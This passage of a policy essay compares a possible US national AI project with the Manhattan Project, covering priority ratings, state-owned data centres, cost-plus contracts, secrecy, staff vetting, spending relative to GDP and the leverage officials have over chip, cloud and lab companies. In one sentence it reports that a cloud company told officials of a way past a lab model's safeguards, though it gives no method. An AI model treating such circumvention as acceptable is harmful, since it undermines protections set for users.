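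The Commission's proposal to give AI goods in general a DX rating would create another problem. If five labs had DX orders for the same processors, the rating would put them ahead of banks and shops but would not determine which lab came first. Officials would face the same problem as in 1941 with the A-1 rating, and would need directives or fixed shares to divide the processors among the labs.

### Who would own the plant

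The government could own a data centre much as it owned K-25. It would pay for the land, the building, the power supply and the processors, and a cloud company would run the site. If the company performed badly or wanted to leave, officials could look for another operator, as they did when DuPont left Hanford. This arrangement would suit the new secure data centre that Harris and Harris describe, and several companies already know how to run one.

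The processors would lose value much faster than a wartime smelter did. Berg and Ho spread the processors' cost over four years. The government's aluminium plants were still useful after the war, and officials used them to set up competitors to Alcoa. A data centre left idle for four years would have outdated processors, though its site and electricity supply could still be valuable. The government would have to keep buying new equipment to keep its influence.

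Owning a plant would give the state much less leverage over a chip designer, whose main assets are its designs, software and engineers. To gain leverage over manufacturing, officials would have to finance a foundry or memory plant in the United States. They would still need an experienced company to run it, and the companies with the most experience are foreign.

A lab's main assets are its researchers and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A contract could make the weights government property, but the researchers could resign, and they would still know how to train another model, just as DuPont's engineers still knew their trade after the company gave up its patent rights. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalized lab in China could fall behind if it lost its best people, even with privileged access to computing power. American researchers would find it at least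 as easy to leave, so seizing a lab might destroy much of what the government wanted from it.

### What a cost-plus contract would add

In 1942 companies wanted the government to bear the cost of plants that might have no other use, and of accidents that no insurer would cover. Today the big technology companies build data centres with their own money and expect commercial customers to use them. For many of these companies, a government contract competes with profitable commercial business.

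Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 processors that cost $1.2 billion a year to own and run, and commercial customers pay $1.75 billion a year to use them. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract with the ordinary maximum fee of 10 per cent, the company would receive $1.32 billion a year, which is $430 million less. Removing the risk might not be worth that much to it. A carmaker in 1942 did not have this choice because the WPB had banned its civilian business.

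The government could still offer things that commercial customers do not. Harris and Harris say labs find it hard to justify spending on security now, because the market does not price in the military importance of their work. A contract that covered all costs could pay for guarded buildings, isolated networks and vetted staff. The government could also promise to cover claims from an accident, and that promise may matter more to a lab than a fee, as it did to DuPont.

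Public money may also become more attractive. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Companies in that position can still raise capital by borrowing or selling shares. But if lenders became nervous, a guaranteed government customer or a publicly financed data centre would be much more attractive, and the government could then direct companies by contract more easily than in a boom.

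### Secrecy and commercial products

The Manhattan District could restrict what each worker knew partly because it did not have to sell plutonium to the public. AI labs sell their models to millions of people and need to tell customers what a new model can do. They cannot keep all their work secret without giving up the business that pays for much of it.

Labs already sell AI, so a project that put military uses first would have to take products away from customers or freeze them while competitors abroad improved theirs. Aschenbrenner answers that civilian uses will come later, as they did when Boeing developed long-range bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. But Boeing was not already selling jet airliners when it built those bombers.

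Companies could separate their secret work from their commercial work. This would probably be practical for cloud companies, which can put secret work in separate buildings, and for chip designers, whose processors could be the same ones they sell to everyone else. It would be much harder for a lab. A secret team could train its own model in a guarded data centre while the rest of the company carried on, but both models would draw on the same research and the same few experts. The commercial products would suffer if the secret team got the best ideas first, but sharing everything between the teams would break secrecy.

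The labs would also lose staff to security checks. According to Harris and Harris, a large fraction of the researchers at leading American labs are Chinese nationals. Officials would face the choice Groves faced over Oppenheimer, but for many more people. A strict rule would remove some of the researchers who made the labs worth directing.

Outsiders could probably find even a well-guarded project, because its data centre would need a large building and a great deal of electricity. People around Oak Ridge likewise knew that something was there. The project could still hide what the model can do and how the researchers trained it.

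### The size of the project and the size of the customer

The Congressional Research Service (2009) put the Manhattan Project's funding in its peak year at 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) and 1 per cent of federal spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put investment in AI data centres at about 0.8 per cent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026.

| | Manhattan Project in its peak year | AI data centres in the US, early 2026 |
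|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP | 0.4 per cent | About 0.8 per cent |
| The same share of 2025 GDP, per year | About $122 billion | About $244 billion |
| Who paid | The federal government | Mainly private companies |
| The government as a customer | Federal spending of all kinds was about 40 per cent of GDP | Pentagon agreements with four labs worth up to $0.8 billion in total |

Companies are thus investing about twice as much in AI data centres, relative to the economy, as the government spent on the bomb at its peak. The AI figure is approximate because Epoch AI adds up data-centre construction, networking equipment and the rise in spending on computers above its earlier trend, and some of that rise may be unrelated to AI. Epoch AI also finds that American spending on computers has closely followed net imports of processors. Much of this investment is therefore spent on equipment from the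 foreign factories that US officials cannot direct.

A national project's budget alone would no longer impress the industry. Congress would have to appropriate about $122 billion a year to match the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, and that would be only half of what the companies were already investing. During the war, by contrast, no private company was building its own uranium plants.

The government was also a far more important customer in the 1940s. If the bomb project took 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of GDP, total federal spending was about 40 per cent of GDP. A company that annoyed Washington risked losing a large part of its market. The four Pentagon agreements of 2025, even at their maximum value, equal about a third of 1 per cent of a year's investment in AI data centres. The comparison is rough, because the agreements pay for services and it leaves out other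 federal purchases, but the government is plainly a small customer.

The bomb project also took little from the rest of the war effort. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts its cost at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, or an average of $5 billion for each of the four bombs or test devices, compared with $64 billion for tanks. Officials could give the District the country's highest priority ratings without stopping other programmes. A project that took over most of the country's AI processors would displace most of the industry's existing customers, so it would meet far more resistance.

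### What separate ownership would prevent

No private executive can order a chip designer, a cloud company and a rival lab to work on one model. Without the state, each lab can use only the computing power it can buy or rent, which limits the size of any one private project. Berg and Ho estimate that simply pooling the country's processors would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and speed up its growth by about a year.

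Separate ownership of chip, cloud and lab companies is a weak barrier to government direction. DuPont, Union Carbide and Chrysler had different shareholders and often different interests, but the Manhattan District still coordinated their work. Because each layer of the AI industry has only a few leading companies, a government would need far fewer agreements than the District did. If antitrust law got in the way, officials could use voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act.

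Separate ownership can even help officials, because if one company refuses, they can act through another. In the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 model, Amazon's cloud business reportedly told officials about a way to get past the model's safeguards, and the Cairo Review predicts that cloud companies will become something like regulators. A lab that rents its computing power cannot easily keep serving customers if its cloud company obeys a government restriction. Officials would have less outside leverage over a company such as Google, which designs its own processors, runs its own data centres and develops its own models. But if its managers agreed, one contract would cover all three.

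Ownership can also change in response to what the state buys. In autumn 1993 William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, invited about two dozen defence executives to dinner at the Pentagon and warned them to prepare for permanently lower military spending. Within a couple of decades the number of defence contractors had fallen from dozens to five, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Washington could change the industry without buying any of the companies because it was their main customer. It does not have that leverage over AI companies today, but it might gain it if a commercial slump left them dependent on government work.

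Officials still have more people to persuade when companies are separately owned. Each company has its own board, lawyers and staff, and any of them could refuse, sue or tell a journalist. The District overcame this with money and secrecy during a war. Without those conditions, several owners could delay a project for a long time and make it harder to hide, even if they could not stop it.

### The conditions that may be missing

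The United States was at war for most of the bomb project, which gave officials legal powers that have since lapsed and changed what companies stood to lose by cooperating. Congress can restore the powers, but companies would still have profitable commercial work they did not want to put aside. An official who wanted to stop that work, as the WPB stopped civilian car production, would need much stronger political support than exists today.

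Aschenbrenner thinks support for a large AI project could appear suddenly. He points to early 2020, when Congress went within weeks from largely ignoring the coronavirus to approving emergency spending worth more than 10 per cent of GDP. Washington's apparent lack of interest therefore doesn't rule out such a project. But Congress can approve money much faster than companies can build chip factories, so a sudden project would have to begin with existing processors.

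Consent matters more at the labs than at the chip and cloud companies. DuPont could have refused to make plutonium but agreed. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use in February 2026 and stayed in business. A lab might agree to a project that defended the country against a foreign attack but reject one that included mass surveillance. Groves never had to negotiate with his contractors over how the Army would use the bomb, since they were selling him a material. Labs sell a product whose behaviour they have shaped, so they are more likely to negotiate over the project's purpose.

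The bomb project also had one customer and an end that everyone could recognise. A company could agree to help until the war was over, and DuPont left soon afterwards. The Commission's target, a system that matches people in every kind of thinking, would be much harder to confirm, since experts could argue for years about whether a model had reached it. Companies would hesitate to accept controls with no clear end, and officials would find it hard to give up those controls. The government's cost-plus contracts at Hanford continued for decades after their wartime purpose had ended.

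Other differences make companies easier to direct now than in 1942. The government had to ask DuPont to invent an industrial process, while AI companies already sell models and computing power. Officials can use rated orders to get much of what a project needs, and can get it sooner because the data centres are already running. Private investors have also paid for the kind of plants that taxpayers had to finance during the war.

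Labs also need help that only governments can give. The Cairo Review lists chips, electricity, building permits, government contracts and access to foreign markets. The government could offer these only to labs that joined a project. That would be slower than an order, but it would not need a declaration of war, and a lab that wanted a large new data centre would find it hard to ignore.
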